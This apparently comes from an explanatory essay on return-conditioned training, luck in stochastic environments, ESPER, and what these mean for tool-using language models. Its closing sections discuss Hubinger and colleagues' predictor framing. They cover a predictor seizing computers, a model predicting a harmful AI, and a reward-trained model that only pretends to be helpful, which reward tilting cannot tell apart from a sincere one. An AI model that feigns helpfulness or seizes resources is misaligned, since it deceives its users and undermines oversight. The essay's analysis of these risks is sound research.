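In other words, once we know the actions, we must learn nothing more about how the world responded from the fact that an episode ended in $z$. A return of 1 from the gamble fails this condition because it shows that the gamble succeeded. The condition always holds in a world without chance. Paster and colleagues note that most of the standard tests for these methods are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

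Their remedy, ESPER, sorts episodes into groups so that knowing an episode's group does not help predict the world's next response. It then labels each episode with its group's average return instead of its own return, and trains the agent to act on those labels. In the coin example, the groups would be the safe episodes, which average 0.6, and the gambles, which average 0.5. Tilting by these averages instead of the individual rewards gives the same 38% as the KL-regularised agent.

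The table shows each method's best average reward on two of the tasks, where the maximum is 1. CQL learns values instead of imitating. In this version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent earned 1 if it made a 128 tile and 0 otherwise.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million recorded steps than with 5% of them, as one would expect if the problem was the target rather than the amount of data. The problem is milder in this puzzle because the reward is only 1 or 0. Conditioning on a win multiplies the probability of each recorded move by how often it led to a win. A move that wins half as often as the best one loses only half of its probability relative to that move, so mediocre moves that sometimes win by luck can still be chosen.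 In a single choice with a yes/no reward, conditioning at least shifts probability towards the better action, but with graded rewards it can favour the worse one, as in the coin example.

These results come from three runs each on small games. ESPER also needs a reasonably accurate model of how the world responds, and it trains two networks against each other, which can be unstable. But the argument about luck does not depend on ESPER working well, because the gambling example follows from the data alone.

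### Consequences for models that use tools

A language model that uses tools faces the same situation, because search results, program output and user replies enter the prefix without the model choosing them. Suppose an agent has to report a figure. It can estimate the figure from what it already knows, which earns 0.6, or query an unreliable database, which returns the exact figure half the time, earning 1, and otherwise returns nothing, earning 0. The estimate is again the safe action and the query is the gamble. What the agent learns depends on how its developers use the rewards.

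| Training method | Share of episodes that query the database |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50% |
| Imitate only episodes that earned 1 | 100% |
| Imitate all episodes that earned at least 0.6 | 33% |
| Imitate episodes weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, with β = 0.2 | 79% |
| Maximise average reward with a penalty on the agent's own tokens, β = 0.2 | 38% |

The figures assume that each method reaches its optimum. Fine-tuning on successful episodes is simple and stable, but here the success threshold can make the agent gamble habitually or act more cautiously than the base model. Reinforcement learning on real tool outputs averages over good and bad luck automatically, because both lucky and unlucky episodes contribute to the update. A developer who prefers fine-tuning could repeat the tool call several times from the same prefix and score the decision to call the tool by the average result.

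Sampling methods need the same care. The resampling used by Hwang and colleagues is biased towards lucky attempts. This does no harm if the attempts are real and the only aim is to keep the best one, but it would mislead an agent that used such weights on simulated attempts to decide what to do in a single real one.

The agent can be uncertain even when nothing is random. The database may always give the same answer to the same query, but the agent may not know whether it holds the figure. Conditioning on success then means inferring that it does. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar inference to explain how a predictor responds to being conditioned on a later event. If we learn that we will discover buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably already there yesterday. This reasoning is sound for a predictor, but using it to decide where to dig would be wishful thinking.

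How much this matters for current tool-using models is unclear. Paster and colleagues did not test language models, and many tools are reliable enough that luck has little effect on the outcome.

### Predictor or agent

Whether developers describe a tuned model as a predictor or an agent affects what they should want from the KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues treat a language model as a generative model, meant to capture a range of texts, rather than a policy, meant to pick the best action. In their view, the penalty helps define the target distribution. They point out that maximising reward alone collapses the distribution, and that methods that fit a target distribution without reinforcement learning have succeeded. They take this to suggest that KL-regularised training succeeds because it fits a distribution.

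Critics of this view reply that a decision-maker with a correct reward should simply give the best answer. If a user wants ten different answers, the reward can include variety, and they see no reason why web text should be the source of that variety. They regard the penalty as a practical device that keeps the model exploring during training and stops it from drifting toward text that the reward model cannot score accurately.

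The disagreement depends partly on how good rewards can become and on what the model is for. If developers will never be able to score some qualities reliably, such as truthfulness on questions that nobody can check, staying close to human text limits the damage from a bad score. Someone who wants a store of knowledge or a forecaster also has a reason to preserve the base model's distribution, but a person using an assistant to book a flight mostly cares about getting it booked. Korbak's side has a weaker case when the model uses tools, because a policy should arguably concentrate on the best action in each situation.

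Hubinger and colleagues draw consequences for safety from the predictor view. They compare a pretrained model to a system that predicts what a set of cameras will show. The cameras stand for the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. In this comparison, prompting the model or fine-tuning it with a KL penalty conditions it on an observation. They assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best available prediction and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. It would then have no incentive of its own to seize computers to improve its predictions.

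A myopic predictor can still have the lookahead of the next-token rule, because predicting the first token well includes taking account of what is likely to follow. But it doesn't pick the token for the sake of what follows. It can also write a plan if it predicts a person who is planning. Hubinger and colleagues think the main danger is in what the model predicts, such as the output of another AI system with harmful aims. For the same reason, they think the model's written reasoning deserves trust only if the model is predicting a trustworthy reasoner.

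Conditioning on a reward may also fail to select the intended situation. A model rewarded for helpfulness might come to predict a helpful assistant or one that pretends to be helpful. If both kinds of assistant write texts with equal rewards, tilting cannot separate them, because it leaves the relative probabilities of those texts unchanged. If the sincere assistant is nine times as likely as the pretender under the base model, it is still nine times as likely after tilting. The ratio would matter later, in situations where the two behave differently.

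Hubinger and colleagues say they are uncertain whether the predictor description fits models after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some of the evidence described earlier counts against an exact fit. A conditional distribution keeps the base model's variety among equally good texts, but training often reduces that variety. Many recent training recipes also omit the penalty that defines the conditional distribution. A model could depart from exact conditioning and still work mostly by prediction.

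The coin example suggests a more direct test. Developers could offer a tuned model choices between certain and uncertain tool results, with known odds and rewards like those used in its training. A model that conditions on success would gamble more as the promised reward grows, even where gambling lowers the average reward, while a model that had learned from real outcomes would not. Passing this test would be evidence that the model allows for events outside its control, but a model with only a habit learned from many similar gambles would also pass.
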